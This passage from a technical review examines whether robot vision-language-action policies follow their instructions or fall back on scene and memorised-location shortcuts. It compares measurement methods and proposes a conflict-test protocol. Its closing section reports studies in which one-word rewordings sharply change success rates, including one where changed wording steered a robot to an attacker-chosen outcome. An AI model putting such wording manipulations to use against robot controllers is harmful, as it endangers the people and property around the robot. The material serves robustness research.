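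The real-robot test is vivid but has the same limitation. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on a UR10e industrial arm and used two of its tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they injected the block-stacking activations under the toy instruction, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they injected the toy activations under the block-stacking instruction, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. The arm did the wrong task in none of 49 trials without injection, and in one of 48 with random activations of the same size.

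They then moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. With injection, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or whatever block was there. Without injection, the same policy went to the object in its new position.

That last result matters most for what an instruction selects, because it shows that this policy adjusted to the move without intervention. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that, in simulation, π0.5 nearly always reaches an object displaced by a distance in this range. Both findings count against attributing every failure on a moved object to a fixed path. The policy can take the object's position into account in earlier layers and still have a fixed path by the last layers.

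Other interventions by Grant and colleagues give more direct evidence about how a policy chooses its task. In SmolVLA, injecting activations into the action expert sent the arm to wrong places, while injecting them into the VLM mostly made it stall. In four of five policies, editing the VLM's activations at the instruction's positions made the robot choose the right task without an instruction, while random edits did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate VLM part. This suggests that in policies with a separate VLM and action expert, the instruction helps select the goal in the VLM and the action expert computes the path.

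### Does the instruction shortcut count as language dominance?

Language outweighs what the camera shows when π0 chooses a destination, and often when π0.5 does. For example, the camera shows the soup can on the right, but the policy associates the word "soup" with a place on the left, so the arm goes left. π0.5 finds the can more often when the words' direct pathway to the movements is removed.

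The instruction shortcut differs from the text dominance that researchers report in VLMs, because the request doesn't contradict the image. The policy learned the wrong location in training, and the word only triggers it. The shortcut is closer to prior override, as when a model associates pirates with parrots and reports one on a pirate's shoulder that isn't in the image. It therefore gives little support to the idea that robot policies inherit a general trust in text from their VLMs.

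Vision also keeps most of its influence over movement. When Shi and colleagues stopped π0.5's movement tokens from reading the image, success fell to 4% in the Goal suite and to zero in the other three. Success fell far less when they stopped the tokens from reading the words.

For a user, this differs from the scene shortcut mainly in the effect of a new instruction. On a familiar table, changing the instruction may not change what OpenVLA-OFT does. It does redirect π0's arm, but to another memorized location, so a clearer request won't help if the object has moved. If the soup and the cream cheese have swapped places, a user may have to ask π0 for the cream cheese to get the soup.

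## Why does robot training weaken the instruction?

Further training can change a VLM's preference for text. Deng and colleagues largely removed it from one model with 1,000 examples, and LIBERO's four main suites alone contain 2,000 recordings. Robot recordings also require less attention to text than the data VLMs learn from. One photograph can go with any number of questions, so a VLM has to read the question. A robot policy can often do without its instruction, because the picture already shows which task the person in the recording was doing.

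### How much the words can add

Let V be the camera image, L the instruction and A the movement that follows. The entropy H(L|V) measures, in bits, how uncertain the instruction still is to someone who has seen the image. H(L|V,A) is the uncertainty that remains once they have seen the movement too. The difference is the conditional mutual information between movement and instruction:

I(A;L|V) = H(L|V) − H(L|V,A)

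The last term can't be negative, which gives an upper limit:

I(A;L|V) ≤ H(L|V)

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A;L|V) is also what the instruction tells a policy about the movement beyond what the image shows. If the image gives the instruction away, the words add nothing. On the grocery table, the limit depends on which requests people recorded there:

| Requests recorded with the same image | Most the instruction can add |
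|---|---|
| soup every time | 0 bits |
| soup 95%, sauce 5% | 0.29 bits |
| soup 50%, sauce 50% | 1 bit |
| ten equally common requests | 3.3 bits |

The second row is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* traces the problem to the training objective, which is to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. A policy that uses the instruction can reach an average loss as low as H(A|V,L), the uncertainty about the action A given the visual input V and the instruction L. A policy that ignores the instruction can only reach H(A|V). The difference is I(A;L|V), the information the instruction adds about the action once the visual input is known. When each scene has only one task, this difference is zero, so a policy that ignores the instruction can imitate the recordings just as well. That policy is also simpler, so according to the paper, training should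 produce it.

The average loss can be small even when the loss on rare requests is large. In the 95-to-5 case, a policy that ignores the words and gives the sauce a 5% chance loses about 4.3 bits whenever the request is for sauce, so training still pushes it to use the words. Whether it learns to do so doesn't depend on the split alone. The real-robot tests by Fang and colleagues had a similar split, 20 to 1, and π0.5 chose the right can almost every time but usually chose the wrong cup.

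*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* also attributes the problem to an imbalance in the recordings, since each contains many images and movements but only one instruction. Once the gripper is closing on the soup, the image already shows what was requested. If the instruction adds 1 bit of information per frame in the first tenth of a recording and none afterwards, it adds only 0.1 bits per frame on average. But this imbalance can't be the main cause, because LIBERO's Goal suite has it too, and policies trained on that suite follow its ten instructions well.

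The instruction shortcut has a similar explanation, since the wording of the instruction fully determines where the robot should go. In the Object suite, the arrangement of objects predicts the instruction, and the instruction predicts the place. A policy trained on these recordings could therefore learn either shortcut, which may be why OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene in that suite while π0 goes to a remembered place.

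*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of this information "information collapse" and argues that it prevents a policy from learning to depend on the words. That claim is too strong, because the limit describes the recordings, and a policy can keep using words that it doesn't need.

Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal suite with a coloured square painted in the corner of every training image, one colour per task, so the image always identified the task. The policy still followed a conflicting instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task indicated by the square only 7% to 8% of the time. They attribute this to the model's existing ability to read instructions, which let it fit the data using the words before it had learned what the squares meant. The fine-tune was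 fairly light, and longer training might have changed the result. The experiment suggests that when two cues are each sufficient, the policy relies on the one it learns first, which in the Object suite is apparently the layout.

### Policies that never saw an instruction

Lian and colleagues measured how much a policy can achieve on images alone. They trained a policy built on the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B without instructions and compared it with the normal version. A missing instruction is therefore not an unfamiliar input for this policy. RoboCasa is a set of simulated household tasks, and SimplerEnv is a simulator that here tested policies trained on real-robot recordings. These are the success rates:

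| Test | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | near 0% |

In RoboCasa, instructions raised the success rate by about three percentage points, and some of that could be chance. The scenes and tasks closely resembled those in training, so the policy could infer from the image what to do. In Goal, where the image fits ten tasks, success without instructions fell to the level of guessing. A policy in that position may make the same guess every time. When Xie and Alanwar gave ordinary policies unreadable instructions in Goal, each policy defaulted to one task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it.

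For SimplerEnv, Lian and colleagues trained on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of real-robot recordings. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable and conclude that shortcuts exist even in varied data. But the loss is averaged over whole recordings, so a small rise could hide serious mistakes at the few moments when the policy selects an object.

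They also treat the near-total failure in SimplerEnv as the key evidence for a vision shortcut. That failure shows that a policy without language copes badly with unfamiliar scenes, but not that the normal policy ignores language. The normal policy's score of 55.2% suggests that instructions mattered a great deal. The RoboCasa result has a similar limit, because it comes from removing the instructions rather than changing them.

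### Auditing the instructions

Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, counted the distinct instructions in datasets that researchers commonly use to train and test VLAs:

| Dataset | Instructions | Distinct | Share distinct | Vocabulary (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 0.02% | 49 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 0.2% | 74 |
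| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 1.72% | 79 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 1.81% | 928 |

In ALFRED, a dataset of household tasks with more emphasis on language, about 80% of the instructions are distinct. RT-1 has few words, and some of them predict one another. For example, its robots often pick up a banana but never move one, so the noun "banana" makes the verb nearly redundant.

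The audit by Wanna and colleagues doesn't establish that low linguistic diversity teaches policies to ignore language, although Hou and Zhao cite its figure of under 2% as a data-level explanation. Wanna and colleagues say they didn't isolate diversity as a cause, and they studied the text without the images. The share of distinct instructions is also a poor guide to H(L|V). If ten requests were each recorded a million times on one table, diversity would be almost zero, yet the policy would need the words every time. Diversity would be 100% in a dataset where every scene had its own sentence and only one task, but the words would add nothing. LIBERO's Goal and Object suites have ten instructions each, but policies follow changed instructions in one and mostly don't in the other.

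Rewording instructions helps less than the increase in distinct instructions implies. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports a robot dataset with 104 distinct instructions for 39,350 episodes, and others with labels such as "Test run". Its developers had a VLM write new descriptions, which raised the share of distinct instructions across their data from 22% to 46%. This corrects bad labels and may help a policy understand new wordings. But suppose ten paraphrases of the soup request are equally common and the soup is still the only task on that table. H(L|V) rises to 3.3 bits, but so does H(L|V,A), because the movement doesn't reveal which paraphrase the person used. The instruction therefore still adds no information about the movement.

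How much robot training weakens the instruction depends on how many tasks share a scene. *RoboFollow* (2026), a benchmark designed around this idea, measures the conditional entropy H(T|S), where T is the task label, which is the same for all paraphrases of an instruction, and S is the starting scene. The benchmark has 75 training tasks in six kinds of starting scene. If the tasks are equally common, the instruction must supply at least 3.6 bits on average to identify the task once the scene is known.

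When a scene allows several tasks, the policy needs the instruction to tell which one to do, but it may still not learn to use it. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on one original LIBERO task and five new ones set in familiar layouts. Success on the new tasks rose from 0% to only 28%, and it was 4% when they trained on the new tasks together with all 40 original ones. The training runs were small and scored on task completion, so some failures may reflect poor handling rather than a failure to follow the instruction.

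### Few words among many image patches

Fang and colleagues suggest another cause. A policy typically receives dozens of word tokens but hundreds or thousands of image tokens, so the words may have too little influence. In their account of attention dilution in VLMs, Wu and colleagues start from the same imbalance but conclude that text dominates. If the imbalance can explain either result, it can't be used on its own to predict whether text or images will dominate.

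The number of tokens also can't explain why one policy behaves differently in different scenes. Xie and Alanwar tested a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites. It completed the swapped instruction in 98% of Goal episodes and 0% of Object episodes, although the number of image tokens was the same in both. The imbalance may still make words easier to neglect in general.

To test these explanations, researchers could train policies on the same recordings with different numbers of image tokens, for example by merging neighbouring patches, and then see how the policies respond to changed instructions. Policies with fewer image tokens should follow the words more if Fang and colleagues are right about token numbers, and less if the attention dilution explanation is right. If redundancy in the recordings is the cause, the number of tokens should matter little, while the number of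 tasks per scene should matter a great deal. The merged images would have to stay sharp enough for the policy to find the objects, because a poorer view could otherwise produce the same result.

### Losing what the VLM knew

Training on robot data can also damage a VLM's ability to understand language and images, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies with PaliGemma, the VLM both are built on. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8%, π0-FAST 9.9% and π0.5 8.2%.

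*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper fall in Qwen3-VL-4B. The model's score on POPE, which tests whether it can tell if a given object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. Mixing in an equal amount of general question-and-answer data did not prevent the decline.

These scores probably overstate how much understanding the models lost. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed without seeing the image would still score far above zero. A score of 0.04% suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. In Aissi and colleagues' examples, π0.5 still produced relevant words such as "Kitchen pan" when it could no longer write a proper caption, so a policy may still understand some of what it reads after it loses the ability to write.

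Experiments that change how the policy learns give better evidence that forgetting affects behaviour. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) report that when asked to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of rubbish instead. They attribute such errors to π0's action expert, which starts with random weights and sends disruptive corrections back into the VLM during training. The policy followed language better when they blocked those corrections and trained the VLM on a simpler encoding of the movements. When they froze the VLM, the policy had a 0% success rate because the VLM's existing representations were not good enough for control.

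*Actions as Language* (2025) attributes the problem to a mismatch between robot data and the web data that VLMs learn from. It changes how the training data represent movements, so that fine-tuning needs to alter the VLM only slightly. The resulting policy kept most of the VLM's abilities and could follow instructions in several languages. The training method therefore matters as well as the choice of tasks. π0.5's training protects the VLM in a similar way to Driess and colleagues' method. This may help explain why π0.5 followed swapped instructions in the Object suite more often than OpenVLA-OFT did.

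Forgetting doesn't explain why the same OpenVLA-OFT policy follows instructions in Goal but not in Object. The policy can evidently still tell instructions apart, but Goal requires it to distinguish only ten sentences, so it may still have lost much of what the words mean. Forgetting therefore explains failures with unfamiliar names better than it explains why a policy familiar with both "soup" and "sauce" fetches the soup whichever one the instruction names.

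Aissi and colleagues' method could help separate the two causes. They blended the weights of π0.5 and PaliGemma, choosing the proportions separately for many small components of the difference between them. VQAv2 accuracy recovered to 48.7%, while success on each of three LIBERO suites changed by less than three points. This shows that those suites depend little on a VLM's general abilities, but it doesn't show whether the blended policy follows instructions any better, because each task came with its usual instruction.

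The blended policy could be tested on LIBERO-CF. If it touched the requested object more often than π0.5 does, forgetting would be part of the cause. If it did no better, the result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the blend partly to reproduce π0.5's movements on LIBERO, and that may have preserved its shortcuts too.

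## How can reliance on each channel be measured?

Researchers have six main ways to measure how much a robot policy relies on its instruction, and these can give inconsistent results for the same policy. Only a conflict test shows directly whether a person can redirect the robot.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share | where the movement tokens gather information | whether that information changed the movement |
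| Gradient | how strongly a tiny change in a token would alter the next movement | what a different sentence would do |
| Removal of an input | whether the policy can succeed without it | whether the policy follows it when it is there |
| Shapley attribution | how much each input adds to success on average | which input wins a conflict |
| Conflict test | which input decides the behaviour when the two point to different tasks | why it decides |
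| Internal intervention | which parts of the network the behaviour depends on | how the undisturbed policy would handle a conflict |

### Attention and gradients

A token can get a lot of attention and still contribute little, because the content it passes on may be small. *Encoded but Not in Control* therefore weights attention by content. For a movement token i and an input token j, the contribution and its share are

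e_ij = Σ A_ij · v_j · W

s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_k ‖e_ik‖

The first sum runs over all layers and attention heads. A_ij is the attention weight, v_j is the content a head reads from token j, and W is the matrix that writes that content into the movement token. Summing s_ij over the instruction's tokens gives the instruction's share.

In π0.5 that share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on a real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Despite the small share on RoboTwin, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut success there by a third, from 72.8% to 48.9%. Success fell by the same proportion in LIBERO's Object suite, where the instruction's share was about 15 times larger. One possible reason for the mismatch is that words can affect the movements through the image tokens, and this measure counts that influence as vision.

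A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, used gradients to find the moments in a task when the instruction matters. They translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages, which lowered average success by 32 to 46 points. For each step t they computed a text-image gradient ratio:

r_t = g_lang / (g_vis + ε)

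Here g_lang is the size of the gradient of the movement with respect to an instruction token, averaged over all instruction tokens. g_vis is the same average for image tokens, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Like the Modality Dominance Index for attention, the ratio compares averages per token, not channel totals. If the ratio is 5 at a step with 11 word tokens and 256 image tokens, the image's gradients still add up to 256 / (5 × 11), or about 4.7 times the instruction's. The ratio is therefore better for comparing steps within a run than for deciding which channel dominates.

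Dong and colleagues used the ratio to compare steps within runs that had English instructions. It tended to be high at the steps where a translation pushed the network's internal state furthest from the English one. They labelled the steps with the highest ratios language-critical. When the robot ran with a translated instruction, they looked up the states from the English runs that were most similar to the current one. If enough of those came from language-critical steps, they shifted the current state towards them.

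To check that the ratio had picked the right steps, they also applied the correction at random steps and at every step. These are the success rates averaged over the nine languages:

| Steps corrected | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Random | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| Every step | 67.1% | 80.5% |
| Language-critical | 67.8% | 81.1% |

Correcting the language-critical steps worked much better than correcting the same number of random steps, so the ratio identifies steps that matter. Correcting only the language-critical steps beat correcting every step by less than a point, which weakly supports the suggestion that corrections at the other steps add noise.

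Gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes, smaller than the differences between real instructions. A policy that has learned to match ten sentences to ten tasks might barely react to a slight change in one sentence, yet switch tasks when given another of the ten. A large reaction also doesn't guarantee that the arm will move toward the right object. *Encoded but Not in Control* compared the planned movements in four policies' intermediate layers under different instructions. Naming another visible object changed these movements more than naming an absent one, and a random sentence changed them most. In most episodes, the arm still moved toward the original object.

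### Removing an input

A blank instruction removes information, but the policy also never saw one in training. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) gave eight policies an empty instruction in LIBERO's Goal suite. A policy that completed the same task every time would score 10%, since the suite has ten tasks. All eight scored less, and π0 and two versions of SmolVLA scored zero in 500 episodes each. The blank instruction must have disrupted these three policies as well as withholding the task.

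There are several ways around this, each with a drawback. The policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions avoids the problem, but it isn't the policy people would use. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) gives the instruction in a language the policy can't follow. To show that it can't, the study reports that an otherwise identical policy, trained without demonstrations in that language, performs at chance. The robot then receives a real sentence instead of nothing, though the words are presumably still unfamiliar to it.

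Xie and Alanwar degraded the instruction gradually. In the Goal suite, they asked OpenVLA-OFT for a task other than the scheduled one. It completed the requested task in 97% of episodes with the original sentence or a paraphrase, 74% with only the content words, 67% with words dropped at random, and 10% to 13% with gibberish or no instruction. π0.5 showed nearly the same pattern. If unfamiliar wording alone caused the failures, a bare list of content words should have lowered the completion rate much more. Gradual degradation therefore gives better evidence that the policy uses the meaning of the words than testing only a blank instruction does.

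Removing an input also doesn't show whether a policy *should* rely on it. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (Yang, Romeres and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that finds its way with a head camera while its wrist cameras see only the floor. Placing objects where only the wrist cameras can see them may stop the robot, although nothing it needs has changed. In 47 simulated skills, corrupting the uninformative sensors lowered average success from 12.5% to 9.4% without the paper's remedy. The paper scores the change in predicted movement separately from the change in success, since a sensor can affect one without much affecting the other. It tests cameras and touch but not language. The same distinction applies to language, because a policy that reacts strongly to its instruction may be reacting to words that don't matter.

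### Shapley attribution

Removing one input at a time can understate its importance if another input makes up for the loss, as the wrist camera does when the outside camera goes dark. Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging what an input adds over all combinations of the other inputs. Let v(S) be the success rate when only the inputs in the set S are intact, and n the number of inputs. The value of input i is

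φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs arrive in random order.

With two channels there are only two orders. Suppose a policy never succeeds with neither input or with language alone, succeeds 70% of the time with vision alone, and always succeeds with both. Then:

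- **Vision** adds 0.7 if it comes first and 1.0 if it joins language, so its value is (0.7 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.85.
- **Language** adds 0 if it comes first and 0.3 if it joins vision, so its value is (0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.15.

The two values add up to 1.0, which is the whole gain from having both inputs.

Scores of 0.85 for vision and 0.15 for language don't show which channel wins a conflict, because none of the four success rates comes from an episode in which the words and the scene point to different tasks. Two policies that handle conflict differently can get these same scores. The first follows any instruction it gets and, when it gets none, does the table's usual task 70% of the time. The second always attempts the usual task but fails in 30% of episodes when the instruction is blank, because a blank instruction disrupts it. If someone asks for the tomato sauce at a table where the usual task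 is to fetch the soup, the first policy fetches the sauce every time and the second fetches the soup. π0 behaved rather like the second policy in LIBERO's long tasks, where it needed a sentence but often did the usual task whatever the sentence said.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, extended the method to ask when each input matters. They applied it to OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks, ten each from the Spatial, Object and Goal suites:

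1. They recorded one successful run of each task and divided it into three to six phases, with boundaries where the arm's movements changed abruptly. They aligned the boundaries with the action chunks, because the policy reads its inputs only once per chunk.
2. They treated each input in each phase as a separate item. The inputs were the outside camera, the wrist camera, the joint readings and the instruction, so a task with five phases had 20 items.
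3. They reran the task from the same start with some items replaced. An average image stood in for a camera view and an empty string for the instruction. They let each rerun play out in full, since one wrong movement changes everything the cameras see afterwards.
4. Testing every combination of 20 items would take about a million runs. They instead added the items one at a time in 128 random orders, which takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs.

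The most important input changed from one phase to the next in 25 of the 30 tasks, so a single figure for the whole episode would hide the change. In the Goal suite, the instruction mattered mainly at the start, and the wrist camera and joint readings mattered more later. This makes sense if the instruction selects the task and the other inputs guide the robot's hand.

The figure of 25 probably overstates how sharply the lead shifts between inputs. Kim and Park allow several inputs to tie for the lead, and the leading group was completely replaced in only 37 of the 92 changes they counted. Some changes may also be due to chance. Twenty items share a total of at most 1, so they average at most 0.05 each, while the method's average error in synthetic tests reached nearly 0.03.

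The blank instruction is a problem here too. Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images in place of the average image, and the rankings of the items agreed fairly well. But they list only the empty string as a replacement for the instruction, so this check doesn't show whether the instruction's value depends on which replacement is used.

Their approach has an advantage over single-step measures, because a small change in movement can ruin a task and a large one may not matter if the arm recovers. They removed the top-ranked items and scored how far success fell, with higher scores for more damaging removals. Their ranking scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a ranking by the immediate change in movement and 0.28 for a random ranking.

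### Conflict tests and how to score them

A conflict test keeps the scene the same but changes the instruction to request a different task. In VLMs, the Text Preference Ratio measures how often the answer follows the text rather than the image when the two conflict. For a robot, the experimenter has to identify which task the arm performed, because a success rate records only whether it performed the requested one.

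Xie and Alanwar checked the completion conditions of every task in the suite after each episode. This separates a policy that did the scene's usual task from one that completed nothing. It also shows that the occasional "success" with gibberish instructions is a coincidence, because the requested task happened to be the policy's default.

Success rates also mix grounding with motor skill. Ide and colleagues tested eight policies by replacing the instruction for one of the ten Goal tasks with the instruction for another. The policies completed the requested task in 76% to 99% of episodes and the original task in none. π0 had the lowest rate, 75.8%, but it succeeded in only 81.2% of episodes with the normal instruction. Both averages cover the same tasks in equal proportion, so most of π0's failures seem to reflect poor motor skill rather than a failure to follow the instruction. A conflict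 score should therefore be reported with the policy's normal success rate on the requested task.

Task success rates can also understate grounding. In the real-robot tests in *Encoded but Not in Control*, π0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials but completed the request in 5.8%. Counting only completed tasks would nearly halve the estimate of how often the policy acted on the instruction. Studies that report a grounding rate are therefore easier to interpret.

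Researchers can also create the conflict by changing the image. *LA4VLA* (2026) gave a policy opposite instructions but replaced the usual image with a mismatched one from the same scene. The policy had seemed to follow its instructions with the usual images, but with mismatched ones, opposite instructions no longer led to clearly different end positions. Some of its apparent instruction-following therefore depended on the image. However, a mismatched image might disrupt even a policy that understands language well, so this result is harder to interpret than one from changing the instruction.

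### Looking inside the network

Internal measurements can suggest why a conflict test came out as it did. Probes are the easiest to misread, because they can detect information that doesn't determine what the robot does. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, probes could identify the requested object even though the arm usually reached for a different one. Guo and colleagues likewise point out that being able to read a robot's written plans and scene descriptions doesn't show that its later behaviour depends on them.

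Blocking a pathway in a policy tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Shi and colleagues stopped the action tokens in the original OpenVLA from attending to the text, and success fell to zero in all four LIBERO suites. Success ranged from 1% to 44% when they blocked attention to the image instead, so language appears to dominate this policy.

However, cutting off one channel's tokens can also remove information from the other channel. OpenVLA places the image before the text, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. By the time the network produces a movement, the text tokens have already collected information from the image, so cutting them off removes some of that information too. Success also fell to zero when Shi and colleagues stopped the text from attending to the image beforehand, which supports this reading.

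These cuts test whether a pathway is necessary. Activation injection can test whether it is sufficient to change the behaviour, as long as researchers inject before the last layers, where the movements are already determined.

### A flaw in LIBERO-Plus

All these tests depend on the experimenter knowing what text the policy received. Ide and colleagues showed that many instructions contained unintended text in LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes LIBERO's camera angles, lighting, layouts and wording to test robustness. For 8,493 of its 10,030 test cases (85%), the benchmark appended the settings that generated the case to the instruction. The request for soup, for example, might end with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Users had already reported the problem and measured how much it reduced one model's performance.

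Ide and colleagues removed the added text and reran ten policies. The table shows success rates for six of them in two suites. SmolVLA-LP is SmolVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data.

| Policy | Object, as delivered | Object, repaired | Goal, as delivered | Goal, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 14.9% | 37.2% | 3.8% | 44.7% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 7.3% | 59.0% | 8.0% | 56.6% |
| π0 | 43.9% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 56.3% |
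| π0.5 | 54.2% | 55.3% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.9% | 69.4% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| X-VLA | 70.3% | 70.5% | 68.3% | 68.8% |

Across all four suites, the repair raised the two SmolVLA models' scores by 18 to 52 points. The other eight models' scores changed by at most 8.2 points. The repair also reversed a ranking in the Object suite, where π0 had led SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points but trailed it by 12.4 points afterwards.

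Filler words hurt the SmolVLA models about as much as the added text did, so the numbers in that text were not the cause. On a sample of Object cases, SmolVLA-LP succeeded 10% of the time with the original text and 62% after the repair. When Ide and colleagues padded the repaired instruction to its original length with words such as "perhaps" and "meanwhile", success fell to 11%.

Much of SmolVLA's failure under a new camera angle in LIBERO-Plus came from the text, though it would naturally have been mistaken for a vision failure. Fei and colleagues found that moving the camera hurt OpenVLA-OFT more than rewording the instructions did. That finding probably still holds, because repairing the text changed the policy's scores by no more than 4.4 points in any suite.

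If the stray text doesn't affect a policy, the policy may be robust or it may be ignoring the instruction. The SmolVLA models were the most sensitive to the stray text, yet they completed the requested task in 83% and 86% of the Goal episodes with a swapped instruction. Following instructions and tolerating irrelevant words are separate abilities, so testing one is a poor way to measure the other.

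### A minimal test protocol

Guo and colleagues recommend testing whether language sets the task by changing how the task is stated while keeping the scene and the robot's abilities the same. Researchers must also move the objects because of the instruction shortcut. A minimal test therefore combines each of three instructions (matched, blank and counterfactual) with each of two object arrangements (usual and moved).

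Take the table where training always paired the scene with fetching the soup, and let the counterfactual request be for tomato sauce. The sauce must stand somewhere other than where it stood in its own training scene, because otherwise recalling that place and finding the bottle would look the same. Each kind of policy should then make first contact as follows:

| Request | Objects | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Finds the named object |
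|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | usual places | soup | soup | soup |
| Soup | moved | soup's old place | soup's old place | soup |
| None | usual places | soup | unclear | unclear |
| None | moved | soup's old place | unclear | unclear |
| Sauce | usual places | soup | sauce's training place | sauce |
| Sauce | moved | soup's old place | sauce's training place | sauce |

The matched request with nothing moved shows how well the policy normally performs, and the experimenter should measure the same baseline for the sauce task. The rows with a blank instruction show what the policy does in response to the scene alone, including whether the arm moves toward the soup or toward the place where the soup used to be. A failure in those rows means little, because the blank instruction itself may have disrupted the policy.

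First contact means the first object the gripper touches, or the place where it closes if it closes on nothing. The experimenter should record first contact and which task, if any, the robot completed.

The objects need to move far enough to reveal the instruction shortcut. Zhang and colleagues' tests of π0.5 showed that a small shift can hide it. The robot must also be able to do the task with the objects in their new positions. Ide and colleagues kept only positions where a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time, which left 27 of their 50. A person could also check each position by steering the arm.

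Test results also depend on how often the policy receives a new camera image. When Ide and colleagues moved objects by 4 to 12 cm, π0.5 succeeded 40% of the time if it carried out 50 actions between images and 90% if it carried out ten. At 20 actions a second, 50 actions take 2.5 seconds, so a policy can seem to neglect vision when it is only working from an old image. X-VLA succeeded 22% of the time with either 30 or ten actions between images, so infrequent images don't explain its failures.

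Small samples are a common weakness. If the true rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 trials, 14 with 50 and 7 with 200. Using the same starting positions for every instruction makes comparisons fairer. Repeating each start with new random seeds also helps, because flow-matching policies begin every action chunk from random numbers. With 50 starts and three seeds, the six conditions take 900 episodes for each pair of scene and request, about a third of what the Shapley analysis needs for a task with five phases. The experimenter should save the exact text that reached the model in every episode.

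## How can small changes in wording redirect a robot?

Small changes in wording, such as a synonym or a typing error, can make a policy fail, and in one study they led the robot to an outcome that an attacker had chosen. This seems to conflict with the finding that many policies do the same task whatever the user types. Differences between policies and scenes explain much of this apparent conflict, but not all of it.

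### One-word changes

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for instructions that mean the same thing and differ by a single edit but lead to very different success rates. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO and π0 in SimplerEnv. The π0 model had been trained on several wordings of each task, which should have made it less sensitive to rewording.

| Policy | Wording | Success | Other wording | Success |
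|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | eggplant called "purple" | 69% | no colour given | 8% |

The second pair presumably comes from a scene outside LIBERO's Goal suite, because in that suite "turn on the stove" is the training instruction and works almost every time. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 19 points for π0 and 56 for π0.5. In one task, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 points, which suggests that the policy reacts to tokens rather than to words. Adding "purple" to the description of the eggplant raised success by 61 points in one task but lowered it by 30 in another.

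These are the largest differences from a deliberate search, so they overstate what a typical user would see. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs for π0.5 and expected about 21 of them to pass their significance test by chance. π0.5 still succeeded in 93.6% of episodes on ten tasks from its fine-tuning when given ordinary rewordings written by a VLM. π0 was less reliable, succeeding 36% of the time with the standard instructions and 23% with requests that people wrote after watching a video of the task.

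The swings were concentrated in tasks on which π0.5 had been fine-tuned. Among those, 44% of the pairs differed significantly, compared with 5% for other tasks, which is about what chance would produce. Convoluted rewordings cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks and only from 52% to 48% on the others. The best wording Watts and Cui could find still raised success on the other tasks from 52% to 66%, so their suggestion that the policy attends to language only where training taught it to is a little too strong.

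All of this can happen without an attacker. If a planner outputs "hot plate" but the controller recognizes only "stove", the robot could fail to do its task.

### Thousands of rewordings

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording more systematically. It used 4,092 new versions of the ten instructions in the Goal suite and changed nothing else. Some versions rename the object, for example "cooktop" for "stove". Others make the request less direct, sometimes to the point of hinting, as in "The stove is still off". Of the 43 types of rewording, 30 do both.

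| Policy | Training instructions | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four times as many tasks | 96.1% | 63.7% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% |
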